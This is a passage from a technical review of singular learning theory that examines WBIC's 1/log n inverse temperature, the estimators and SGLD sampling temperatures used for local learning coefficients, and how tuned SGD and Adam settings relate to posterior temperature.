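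|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 1.97 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 3.11 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 4.26 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 5.41 | 1.96 |

A vague prior spreads its probability over many values of the mean that the data rule out, which raises the free energy by about ½ log v. WBIC leaves out most of this increase, because at β = 0.256 the data already outweigh the prior. The missing term does not grow with n, so the theorem still holds, but log n grows so slowly that β* can stay far from 1/log n. With v = 1,000 and 50,000 observations, β* is 0.056, while 1/log n is 0.092. With d such means, β* is the same and the error in the free energy is d times as large.

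In simulations of this model, Friel and colleagues also found that larger prior variances made WBIC less accurate, and that it usually overestimated the evidence and so underestimated the free energy. On their real datasets, it erred in both directions. For 42 specimens of pine, with wood density as a predictor of strength, β* was about 0.19 and 1/log n was 0.267. The free energy was 310.13, and WBIC gave 308.34. WBIC erred by almost the same amount in a rival model, so its ratio of the two models' evidences was close to the exact one, averaging 4,469 against 4,554. Under a much tighter prior, WBIC was too high instead (331.04 against 327.23), and it gave a ratio of 4.5 where the exact value was 10.

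In a logistic regression on 532 diabetes records, WBIC with a vague prior gave 251.5, compared with 257.3 from a standard approximation to the free energy. With what the paper calls a unit information prior, meant to carry as much information as one observation, both gave 244.34. This agreement may not mean that a good prior removes the problem, because the covariance printed in the paper is far too narrow for a unit information prior. It shrinks like 1/n², which would hold the coefficients almost fixed and make A(β) nearly the same at every β. If the researchers used the printed formula, the agreement is little evidence about 1/log n.

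Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, attributes the overestimated evidence to a constant-order term in WBIC. Adjusting for this term reduced the bias in experiments on regular and singular models. We can calculate the term for a correctly specified regular model. Near the minimum, A(β) is nL_n at the best fit to the sample plus d/(2β). The best fit adapts to noise in the sample, so its total loss is on average about d/2 below that of w_0. WBIC is therefore about d/2 below nL_n(w_0) + (d/2) log n on average.

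### Recovering λ at other temperatures

The constant 1 matters much less if the aim is to find λ. Suppose one measures A at two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, that are different multiples of 1/log n. The unknown nL_n(w_0) cancels from the difference, which leaves the estimate

λ ≈ (A(β₁) − A(β₂))/(1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

Watanabe proves that this estimate converges to λ as n grows, for any choice of the two constants. He tested it with constants 1 and 1.5 on reduced-rank regression, a linear network with a narrow middle layer, for which the exact λ is known. The network had six inputs and six outputs, the true rank was 3, and each of 100 datasets had 500 examples. To avoid a second sampling run, he reweighted the draws at β₁ to approximate draws at β₂.

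| Rank of the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact λ | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Average estimate | 5.50 | 9.93 | 13.44 | 14.69 | 15.74 | 16.53 |

This theorem applies only if both temperatures are well above the Bayesian posterior's temperature of 1. At β = 1, the random terms are as large as λ/β. In a correctly specified regular model they cancel it on average, because A(1) is d/2 above the loss at the best fit, which is about d/2 below the loss at w_0.

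**Estimating λ from a variance.** As β₂ approaches β₁, the two-temperature formula becomes a derivative. A has slope −Var_β(nL_n), and λ/β has slope −λ/β², so

λ ≈ β² Var_β(nL_n).

Imai (2019) proposed this estimator, which needs only one temperature, in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*. "Real log canonical threshold" is the algebraic geometry term for λ. The estimator is exact for the loss w^(2k) with a flat prior, because nw^(2k) then has a gamma distribution with mean λ/β and variance λ/β².

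Imai compared the estimators by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, a case where λ is 0.75. The comparison used 1,000 simulated datasets for each sample size.

| Estimator | Mean, n = 50 | Mean, n = 1,000 | Standard deviation, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, constants 1 and 1.1 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.887 |
| Two temperatures, constants 1 and 2 | 0.863 | 0.777 | 0.137 |
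| Two temperatures, constants 1 and 11 | 0.877 | 0.778 | 0.088 |
| Variance at β = 1/log n | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.139 |
| Variance at β = 1 | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.272 |

Two close temperatures give a very noisy estimate because the formula divides the sampling errors by a small number. The variance at β = 1 is noisier than the variance at β = 1/log n, and in general does not converge to λ. Its average tends to λ plus the slope of the singular fluctuation ν at β = 1.

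Imai also reports large errors for the reweighting shortcut, with an average of 1.430 at n = 1,000 with constants 1 and 1.1. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because for a small gap, reweighting one set of draws must give nearly the same result as the variance of those draws, which averaged 0.764. An implementation error seems more likely than a flaw in the method, especially as the shortcut worked well for Watanabe.

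According to Imai, β_0 = 1 is also the best constant for the variance estimator, at least to leading order. The argument uses a temperature at which the excess is exactly λ/β and treats it as β*, the temperature at which A equals the free energy. These are separate conditions, and Watanabe proved that the temperature is close to 1/log n only for β*.

**Using the loss of averaged predictions.** Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, replace the second temperature with the training loss T_n of the predictions averaged over the ordinary posterior:

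λ ≈ (WBIC − nT_n)/log n.

They fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 draws from a single one. The exact λ is again 0.75.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, constants 1 and 1.5 | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, constants 1 and 5 | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Two temperatures, constants 1 and 1,000 | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| Variance at β = 1/log n | 0.754 | 0.131 |
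| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The row with the constant 1,000 shows that a wide gap also has a drawback. Its second posterior is about 150 times colder than the Bayesian posterior and lies almost at the best fit to the sample. As Watanabe warns, the best fit in singular models can have a much lower total loss than w_0, and using it as the reference point makes λ look too large.

Takio and Suzuki attribute their estimator's low variance to its large denominator, log n, which no choice of a second temperature can shrink. They present the removal of β as an advantage, though the method still samples at 1/log n and also needs the ordinary posterior. Their estimator is also less sensitive to a faulty sampling run. In one run on a four-component mixture with λ = 1.25, the variance estimator gave 4.07 and the empirical-loss estimator gave 1.59, because a variance, unlike an average, squares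 the outliers.

### What a match with SGD would mean

The derivation of 1/log n does not involve an optimiser. Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, points out that WBIC assumes sampling has reached the tempered posterior, and proposes a version for training that stops earlier. Ohzeki writes the distribution of the final parameters as exp(−nL_R(w)) times a smooth factor, where L_R is an "effective loss" that depends on the algorithm and the length of training. WBIC's calculation then still holds with L_R in place of L_n. Ohzeki presents this as a modelling step, not as a theorem about all learning algorithms. Even in this version, 1/log n enters only after training, when the analyst tempers the effective loss to estimate a free energy, so it does not describe the algorithm's temperature.

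The derivation also does not show that 1/log n is a good inverse temperature for prediction. Watanabe treats the free energy and the loss on new data as different criteria, and defines the loss on new data with predictions averaged at β = 1. By the formula (λ/β + ν)/n for the expected excess loss of a single draw, a draw at β = 1/log n has about six times the expected excess loss of a draw from the ordinary posterior (β = 1) in a correctly specified regular model with 50,000 examples.

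An SGD run could still have β = 1/log n. In the earlier example with isotropic noise, this happens at a gradient variance of about 0.55. If the run also sampled the tempered posterior faithfully, the average of nL_n along its path would equal WBIC, so the training loss would give an estimate of the free energy without extra computation. But η, B and σ² would determine the run's temperature, so WBIC would not explain it. The match would also fail on a larger dataset if η, B and σ² stayed the same. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 examples halves SGD's β from 0.092 to 0.046, while 1/log n falls only to 0.087.

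## The temperatures at which SGLD estimates the local learning coefficient

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the volume exponent around one trained network, by sampling a tempered posterior near that network. The original method uses WBIC's inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, but several later studies sample at much higher temperatures. One reason is that the usual sampler is a modified form of SGD, and its minibatch noise can overwhelm the effect of the chosen temperature.

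### The estimator and the sampler

Let w* be the trained parameters. Lau and colleagues keep the sampler close to w* with a Gaussian prior centred there:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The localisation strength γ acts like the stiffness of a spring that ties w to w*. The LLC estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(average of L_n − L_n(w*)),

with the average taken over this distribution. It is the rule that average excess loss equals λτ, solved for λ with τ = 1/(nβ). At β = 1/log n, the average of nL_n is also a local version of WBIC.

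For a large network the average has to come from a sampler. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) costs little more per step than SGD:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[nβ ĝ_m(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε ξ_t.

Here ε is the step size, ĝ_m is the average gradient over a minibatch of m examples, and ξ_t is a fresh draw of standard normal noise. Apart from the spring term, the update is SGD with learning rate η = εnβ/2 plus injected noise of variance ε per parameter.

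The minibatch adds variance η²σ²/m if the gradient noise is isotropic. For small steps, noise of variance v per step gives a temperature of v/(2η), so the sampler runs at

τ = 1/(nβ) + εnβσ²/(4m).

The injected noise produces the nominal temperature 1/(nβ). The rest is SGD's usual temperature, ησ²/(2B), at this learning rate and batch size. The ratio of minibatch noise to injected noise is

ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m).

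The ratio approaches zero as ε does, so SGLD samples the right distribution in that limit. At a fixed ε, the ratio grows with the square of nβ.

### When minibatch noise takes over

This example compares nβ = 30 with β = 1/log n for a dataset of 2^20 (about a million) examples, with ε = 0.00005 and m = 1,024.

| | nβ = 30 | β = 1/log n |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | 30 | about 75,600 |
| Learning rate η | 0.00075 | 1.89 |
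| Nominal temperature | 0.033 | 0.000013 |
| Minibatch noise relative to injected noise | 0.00001σ² | 70σ² |
| Temperature at σ² = 1 | 0.033 | 0.00094 |
| Curvature above which the steps diverge | about 2,700 | about 1.06 |

At nβ = 30, minibatch noise is negligible for any plausible gradient variance. But at β = 1/log n and σ² = 1, the sampler runs at about 71 times its nominal temperature. The estimator still multiplies the excess loss by the nominal nβ, so the estimate λ̂ would be about 71 times too large.

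In practice the second sampler would probably diverge first, because a learning rate of 1.89 is unstable in every direction with curvature above 1.06. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) cites an estimate of 150 for the largest curvature of a trained image classifier with 270,000 parameters.

For a quadratic loss, small steps and a weak spring, minibatch noise adds ε(nβ)² tr(C)/(8m) to the estimate, however the noise is divided among the directions. If per-example gradients at the minimum have a root-mean-square length of 10, tr(C) is 100 and the added error is about 0.0005 at nβ = 30. Multiplying nβ by 100 would raise it to about 5.

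At a fixed step size, the sampler's temperature falls as nβ increases until the two kinds of noise are equal, at nβ = 2√(m/(εσ²)), and then rises. With the step size and batch size above and σ² = 1, the temperature is lowest at an nβ of about 9,050, where it is 0.00022, twice the nominal temperature.

A smaller ε solves the problem but requires more steps. To keep the noise ratio constant, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/(nβ)². A direction with curvature h takes about 2/(εnβh) steps to equilibrate, so the number of steps grows in proportion to nβ. At the same noise ratio, sampling at nβ = 75,600 takes about 2,500 times as many steps as sampling at nβ = 30.

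Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers under the colder setting on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices. The exact LLC of these networks is known. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ was about 72,400. Each minibatch had 500 examples, and each chain ran for 50,000 steps.

By the formula above, keeping the noise ratio below 0.1 at σ² = 1 requires ε below about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Directions with curvature 0.01 would then take about 70,000 steps to equilibrate, which is more steps than the whole chain has.

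In these tests, plain SGLD diverged in a significant fraction of runs on networks with about 10 million parameters at the step sizes that brought its average error close to zero. Two adaptive versions, which use recent gradients to rescale each parameter's step as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

In smaller networks, SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical minima but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. Slow equilibration is one possible cause, because a chain that starts at the minimum needs time to build up its excess loss.

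No exact LLC is available for ordinary networks, so errors in the estimates are harder to notice. Hitchcock and Hoogland also sampled the weights of single attention heads in a small language model. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned invalid numbers, making the failure obvious, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

### Published choices of nβ

Hoogland and colleagues, who tracked the LLC of small transformers during training, replaced the dataset size n in n/log n with the batch size m. This gives nβ = m/log m, which is about 21.7 for m = 100. Later work on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input used nβ = 30. Chen and Murfet depart from β = 1/log n for a practical reason, which is that SGLD is better behaved at other temperatures. They report nβ = 10 for recent experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B.

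Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, sampled the same kind of local posterior to estimate susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how an average over the posterior, such as the average loss, responds to a small change in the data distribution. They tried many combinations of ε, nβ and γ with an RMSProp sampler and rejected those whose loss had large spikes, failed to level off, or levelled off at different values in different chains. They chose nβ = 50 for a transformer that models connected clusters on a lattice and 1,385 for one that predicts the motion of colliding grains.

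*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) fixed nβ at 10,000 for small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. If n is the usual 60,000 training images, β is about 0.17, while 1/log n is about 0.091.

The last column below gives γ/(nβ), the curvature at which the spring pulls as hard as the loss.

| Work | nβ | Basis for the choice | γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
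| Lau and colleagues | n/log n | Local version of WBIC | depends on γ |
| Hitchcock and Hoogland | 72,400 | β = 1/log n, with n = 1,000,000 | 0.000014 |
| Cai | 10,000 | Fixed measurement scale | varied |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, grains | 1,385 | Stable sampling | 0.0007 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, lattice | 50 | Stable sampling | 0.01 |
| Transformers for in-context regression | 30 | Sampler tuning | – |
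| Hoogland and colleagues | m/log m, 21.7 for m = 100 | Batch size in place of n | – |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | Better-behaved sampler | 30 |

These values are not all on one scale. The grain model's loss is a squared error, so its nβ of 1,385 depends on the units of position and velocity. The rule m/log m also makes the posterior depend on the batch size, which is a computational setting. Increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 examples should only reduce the sampler's noise, but it also raises nβ from 21.7 to about 145, which changes the distribution being sampled.

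Chen and Murfet justify other temperatures with Watanabe's theorem, which allows β = β_0/log n for any positive constant β_0. But the theorem holds β_0 fixed as n grows, so nβ must grow too. If nβ stays at 30, the posterior does not concentrate as n grows. For n = 2^20, nβ = 30 corresponds to β_0 ≈ 0.0004. The theorem describes the limit of large n, so it gives little assurance at that value.

Besides lowering minibatch noise, hot sampling reduces the error that arises when training stops short of an exact minimum, as it usually does. A sampler that starts on a slope moves downhill, which lowers the estimate λ̂. For a loss that is exactly linear with gradient g, Cai shows that λ̂ equals −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, even though a linear loss has no curvature. With |g| = 0.1 and γ = 300, this is −0.003 at nβ = 10 and about −3,300 at nβ = 10,000. In Cai's networks, the estimate averaged −3,161 after the first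 epoch of training.

The estimator also multiplies any error in the reference loss L_n(w*) by nβ. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimate this loss from a single minibatch of 500. If individual losses have standard deviation s, the resulting error in λ̂ has a standard deviation of about 3,200s. With nβ = 30 and a minibatch of 1,024, the standard deviation would be 0.94s.

The formula for minibatch noise changes for RMSProp samplers, which divide each parameter's step by roughly the root-mean-square size of its minibatch gradients and scale the injected noise to match. If c_i is the gradient variance of parameter i, the ratio of minibatch to injected noise is at most about ε(nβ)²√(c_i/m)/4. This bound is a negligible 0.00006√(c_i/m) for the lattice model of Hitchcock and colleagues, and about 0.04 for the grain model at c_i = 1. Both samplers therefore probably ran close to their nominal temperatures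 once they had equilibrated.

### What a hot sampler cannot resolve

A sampler at temperature τ moves almost freely between parameters whose losses differ by much less than τ. Suppose a language model has learned a word pair that accounts for one in 10,000 of its predictions, and that losing the pair would raise the loss on each of those predictions by 5. The average loss would rise by 0.0005. At nβ = 30, losing the pair lowers the posterior density by only 1.5%, so the weights that store it hardly affect the LLC estimate. At nβ = 75,600, losing the pair lowers the density by a factor of about e^38, so the sampler practically never leaves the region where the weights store it.

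The temperature can also determine which exponent the estimator measures. Consider a single parameter with excess loss 0.005w² + w⁴. Close to the minimum the quadratic part dominates, so λ = 1/2. Further out the quartic part dominates, and w⁴ alone would give 1/4. With exact sampling and no spring, the estimates are:

| nβ | λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 75,600 | 0.39 |
| 1,048,576 (ordinary Bayes for n = 2^20) | 0.48 |

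At nβ = 30, the estimate reflects only the quartic walls. But the estimate does not always rise as the temperature falls. For a valley with a quartic floor and quadratic walls, it drops from 1/2 at high temperature to 1/4 at low temperature.

Lowering the temperature may also bring λ̂ to its exact value only very slowly. For the excess loss u²v², Cai derives the formula

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58).

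The exact λ is 1/2. With γ = 1/4, the estimate is 0.38 at nβ = 30 and 0.43 at nβ = 10,000. An estimate of 0.49 would require nβ of about 10^41, which is far too large for any dataset.

Chen and Murfet give a theoretical account of what the estimator misses in language models, in which the temperature sets how fine a pattern the estimator can detect. They split the statistical relation between a text and its continuation into patterns called modes and rank them by strength. For one simple kind of word pair, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. Dropping the weak modes gives a simpler data distribution and therefore a simpler loss.

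Their theorem compares two SGLD chains that receive the same injected noise, one using the full data distribution and the other the simplified one. For a constant step size and large samples, the two LLC estimates differ, with high probability, by at most about

(nβ)²QA/(γ − nβM) + 2nβB.

The quantity A limits how much the dropped modes change the gradient, and B limits how much they change the loss. Q limits the slope of the loss, and M limits its curvature. The bound grows with nβ, so at a lower temperature it guarantees that the two estimates stay close only if A and B are smaller, which means dropping fewer modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature controls the resolution, and that estimates at lower temperatures should include rarer word pairs.

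This could also explain why LLC estimates look sensible for networks that are not at a minimum of the true loss. A trained network may be at a minimum of the simplified loss, which contains only the modes the network has learned.

The resolution argument is plausible, and the word-pair example above agrees with it, but the theorem does not prove it, because an upper bound that grows with nβ does not show that the actual difference grows. Chen and Murfet support the claim with the theorem, not with a series of estimates at different temperatures, and they note that researchers had barely studied the effect of β except when tuning samplers.

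The theorem also requires nβM < γ, which puts it in a regime where the estimator no longer measures the LLC well. With the spring included, a quadratic direction of curvature h contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to λ̂, instead of the full ½. The condition means that nβh is below γ in every direction, so every direction contributes less than half its proper amount. When nβh is far below γ, the estimate is about nβ tr(H)/(2γ). It then measures total curvature and rises in proportion to nβ, whatever modes the data contain.

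In the Pythia experiments, nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so the condition is M < 30. Chen and Murfet found no published curvatures for large transformers to compare with this limit, but the figure of 150 for the image classifier is well above it. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which raises the limit to 120 but makes the spring dominate even more.

The conclusion may hold more widely than the proof shows, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the loss drives the two chains apart as quickly as M permits. In a valley that curves upward, the loss pulls them together instead.

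Short chains can make a sampler colder than its nominal temperature. The Pythia chains had 100 steps, with ε of 0.0001 or 0.00001. In a direction where only the spring acts, the variance after 100 steps is 95% of its long-run value when ε is 0.0001, but only 26% when ε is 0.00001. At a curvature of 30, the smaller ε gives about 45%. An estimate from such a chain therefore depends on ε and the number of steps as well as nβ and γ.

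### The variance estimator and its 2026 correction

One sampling run can show how λ̂ changes with temperature. If γ is fixed and the sampler reaches its target distribution, differentiating the estimator gives

dλ̂/d log(nβ) = λ̂ − (nβ)² Var(L_n).

The subtracted quantity is Imai's variance estimator of λ. The usual estimate, λ̂, is therefore locally independent of temperature exactly when it equals Imai's. If λ̂ is larger, it rises as the temperature falls.

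The variance estimator needs no reference loss, which is useful for a network still in training, but it is sensitive to noise in the loss measurements. Averaging minibatch losses over a long chain removes most of the noise from their mean. The noise still adds to their variance, however long the chain, and the estimator multiplies that added variance by (nβ)².

Cai corrects for this with the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE). At each retained point of the chain, SIVE measures the loss on N separate minibatches, independent of those that drive the sampler. It uses the spread among these N measurements to estimate the noise left in their average, then subtracts that noise from the variance of the averages along the chain. Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of the true variance of the loss along the given path, even if the chain has not equilibrated.

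One test used an excess loss of u², for which the exact λ is 0.5, and nβ = 10,000. The sampler's finite steps raise the expected estimate to 0.554. Artificial noise with a standard deviation of only 0.002 raised the uncorrected estimate to 6.83, even with 64 measurements averaged at each point, while SIVE gave 0.58.

Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST and applied the estimators at successive checkpoints. The table shows averages over the five networks.

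| Epoch | λ̂, relative to the checkpoint's loss | Uncorrected variance | SIVE | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

In all five networks, the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 while SIVE rose, so measurement noise had hidden the direction of the change. The correction was this large only because the sampler ran at a low temperature. It removed 621 at epoch 40, but with the same loss noise at nβ = 30 it would remove about 0.006.

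SIVE fell early and then rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and spring strength, but the rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss variation that follows the local slope. The rise therefore does not establish that the networks' LLC increased, so Cai treats SIVE as a measurement at a particular scale, not as an estimate of the exact LLC.

SIVE also does not correct the sampler's temperature. In the notation used here, the MNIST runs had ε = 0.00001 and m = 1,024, so minibatch gradients contributed about 0.24σ² times the injected noise. At σ² = 1, the chain's temperature would be 24% too high, and SIVE would accurately measure the variance at that temperature instead of the intended one.

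If the chains were nevertheless close to their target, the table implies that λ̂ still depended on temperature. At epoch 100 the gap between λ̂ and SIVE is 145, so doubling nβ would raise λ̂ by about 100.

### Does the estimate apply at SGD's temperature?

The earlier example of SGD with isotropic noise, where η = 0.1 and B = 128, has nβ = 2,560/σ². If σ² = 1, an LLC sampler with nβ = 30 is about 85 times hotter than the SGD run it is meant to describe, and one with nβ = 75,600 is about 30 times colder.

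The gap can be far larger. In the earlier example, with a million parameters and per-example gradients of length 10, SGD has nβ = 25.6 million. Even if all the gradient noise lay in 1% of the directions, SGD would have nβ = 256,000 in those directions. A sampler at nβ = 30 would then explore losses that SGD almost never reaches once it has settled.

The difference doesn't matter if λ̂ is constant across the intervening temperatures, since the excess loss then follows λτ. Otherwise, the ranking of two networks can depend on the temperature. For example, a valley with excess loss 0.005w² + w⁴ gives λ̂ = 0.25 at nβ = 30 and 0.39 at nβ = 75,600, while a two-parameter valley with excess loss u⁶ + v⁶ gives 1/3 at every temperature. The first valley is therefore ranked as simpler than the second at the higher temperature but more complex at the lower one.

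Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, all of which raise SGD's temperature in the isotropic formula, led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Under the published definition, the estimator uses β = 1/log n for every run, which gives an nβ of about 4,600 for 50,000 images. The results therefore suggest that SGD at higher temperatures ends in regions that look simpler when all runs are measured at the same temperature. They do not show how those regions look at each run's own temperature, which would require a different nβ for each run. For example, a tenfold higher learning rate requires a tenfold lower nβ if σ² stays the same.

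Sampling at nβ = 2B/(ησ²), with σ² measured during the run, would bring SGLD's temperature closer to SGD's. SGLD would still not reproduce SGD's distribution when the gradient noise differs across directions, because SGLD's injected noise has the same strength in every direction.

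## Whether tuned learning rates and batch sizes imply a fixed posterior temperature

Comparing datasets of different sizes can test whether tuned SGD keeps to one posterior temperature, even without a measured gradient variance σ². If σ² stays the same as the dataset size n grows, each Bayesian temperature requires a different change in the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. Researchers who tune learning rates and batch sizes have measured how the best ratio changes with n.

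### How each temperature changes with n

With isotropic noise and fixed settings, nβ = 2B/(ησ²) for SGD stays the same as the dataset grows, so β falls as 1/n. The last column shows how η/B changes when the dataset grows from 50,000 to 500,000 examples.

| Rule | nβ | β | η/B of a matching SGD run | From 50,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with fixed η and B | constant | proportional to 1/n | constant | unchanged |
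| SGLD with fixed nβ | constant | proportional to 1/n | constant | unchanged |
| Ordinary Bayes, β = 1 | n | 1 | proportional to 1/n | falls 10-fold |
| β = 1/log n | n/log n | 1/log n | proportional to (log n)/n | falls 8.2-fold |

SGLD with a fixed nβ, the usual choice in recent LLC work, therefore scales as untuned SGD does.

Any fixed β gives the same 1/n law, so the scaling test can't distinguish ordinary Bayes from a cold posterior at β = 10. It can barely distinguish either from β = 1/log n, which gives (log n)/n. On a log-log plot, (log n)/n has a slope of −0.91 at 50,000 examples and −0.96 at 100 billion, compared with −1 for a fixed β. A slope near 0 would rule out all of these, as long as σ² is constant.

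### Smith and Le's batch-size law

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 800 hidden units on MNIST digits, using momentum and no weight penalty. In the basic experiment they used 1,000 images and a constant learning rate of 1. Training failed with batches smaller than about 10. Among larger batches, test accuracy after 10,000 steps was highest at an intermediate size.

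They explained this peak with a "noise scale", g = η(n/B − 1), which is close to ηn/B for small batches. With isotropic noise, 1/β equals gσ²/2, so holding g fixed also holds β fixed. If one value of g is best, the best batch size should grow in proportion to both η and n. Momentum multiplies g by 1/(1 − μ), so the best batch size should grow by that factor too.

All three predictions held, at least over part of the range. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, and it followed the momentum rule closely. It was proportional to n only above about 20,000 images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this range covers at most a factor of three. Over that range, a fixed β predicts a threefold increase in the best batch size, and β = 1/log n predicts a 2.7-fold increase. Such an experiment could not detect so small a difference.

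The value of the preferred β is also unknown. With 1,000 images, a batch size of 30 and momentum of 0.9, the isotropic formula gives β = 0.006/σ², but Smith and Le do not report σ².

Two of the three results could instead be explained by the number of passes through the data. In the learning-rate experiment, each run lasted 10,000/η steps, which is 10,000B/(ηn) passes. The dataset-size experiment used η = 1 and 10,000 steps, so the same expression applies. If test accuracy peaked at a certain number of passes, the result would be the same proportionality as if it peaked at a certain noise scale. The momentum experiment counts against this explanation, because the best number of passes changed with μ. Smith and Le also say that test accuracy converges as training continues.

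Adding a weight penalty greatly reduced the advantage of small batches. Their gradient noise may have partly substituted for a prior, which the original runs lacked. If so, the best noise level in those runs is a poor guide to the temperature of a posterior that already includes a prior.

A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street rewrites the law as η/B ∝ 1/n and derives it from posterior sampling, in which each example should move the parameters half as far when there is twice as much data. The post also notes that a single draw may predict better if it comes from a posterior sharpened to some temperature T. Tuning η/B for accuracy then implicitly tunes T as well, so even a perfect 1/n law would be evidence only that β is constant, not that it equals 1.

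### Temperatures defined without n

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses "temperature" for a quantity that is about η/B for SGD with small batches and contains neither n nor σ². It relates this temperature to the noise scale tr(C)/|G|², where G is the full gradient. This noise scale differs from Smith and Le's and is roughly the batch size at which the noise in a minibatch gradient is as large as the gradient itself.

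Near a quadratic minimum, the Lyapunov equation gives the average of |G|² as η tr(HC)/(2B). The noise scale is then

2B tr(C)/(η tr(HC)),

which is inversely proportional to η/B. (The paper prints H² where this formula has H, which gives the wrong units but the same dependence on η/B.) A hotter run sits higher on the walls of the valley, where the gradient is larger relative to its noise.

To test this, McCandlish and colleagues briefly lowered η/B by a factor of 16 during training, by changing η, B or both. The noise scale rose about 16-fold each time and returned to roughly its old value afterwards, both in an image classifier trained by SGD and in a language model trained with the adaptive optimiser Adam. This is good evidence that η/B controls the size of the fluctuations. But the same prediction follows from any constant C, so the experiment doesn't determine β.

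*Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging* (Gomez-Uribe, 2022) plots test error against η/B for a ResNet with 2.8 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum 0.9 and a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero. Runs with different learning rates and batch sizes fell on nearly the same curve, and test loss was lowest at an initial η/B of about 0.0002. For that ratio, the isotropic formula with momentum gives β = 0.02/σ², so ordinary Bayes (β = 1) would require σ² = 0.02, and β = 1/log n would require σ² of about 0.22.

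The single curve did not appear with every version of SGD. Without momentum or a schedule, the best η/B seemed to be higher for smaller batches. With momentum but no schedule, the batch sizes gave separate curves, and raising η/B made test performance worse even when η/B was very low. This failure matters because constant-rate SGD with momentum is closer than the scheduled runs to the process that the stationary theory describes. Every run also used 50,000 training images, so the scaling with n was not tested.

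### What n means when training uses each example once

In these image experiments, SGD passed over a fixed dataset many times, but language models are often trained on most of their text only once. In a single pass, every minibatch is a fresh sample, so SGD follows noisy gradients of the expected loss instead of the loss on a finite training set, and n affects training only by setting the length of the run.

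One can still define a posterior for the data used so far. After t steps SGD has used Bt examples, and the ordinary posterior for them has τ = 1/(Bt). Setting this equal to ησ²/(2B) gives

η = 2/(σ²t).

To stay at β = 1 throughout, the learning rate would have to fall as 1/t, whatever the batch size.

With a constant learning rate η, the influence of a minibatch of B examples fades over about 1/(ηh) steps, or B/(ηh) examples, in a direction with curvature h. If the noise variance equals the curvature, as it does for a correctly specified model, nβ in that direction is 2B/(ηh), twice that number of examples. The effective sample size then reflects how many recent examples still influence the parameters, and a longer run does not increase it.

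For language models, n usually counts tokens, the words or word pieces that the model predicts, because the training loss is an average per token, so B must also count tokens. The gradients of tokens in the same text may be correlated. If they are, the noise in a batch differs from C/B even when the texts are drawn independently.

### The best settings for language models

Most of these models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so the conversion to a temperature needs a correction. Like RMSProp, Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If noise dominates, this size is √(c_i/B), where c_i is the gradient variance of parameter i. The parameter's effective learning rate is then η√(B/c_i), and its temperature is

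τ_i = η√(c_i/B)/2.

So under Adam η/√B takes the place of η/B, and a fixed β requires it to fall as 1/n. (In the brief intervention by McCandlish and colleagues, η/B still worked with Adam, possibly because Adam's gradient averages take about 1,000 steps to adjust fully.)

In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. When they tuned learning rate and batch size together, the best batch size grew as the 0.46 power of the number of tokens and the best learning rate as the 0.09 power. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell as the number of tokens grew, with an exponent of about −0.25.

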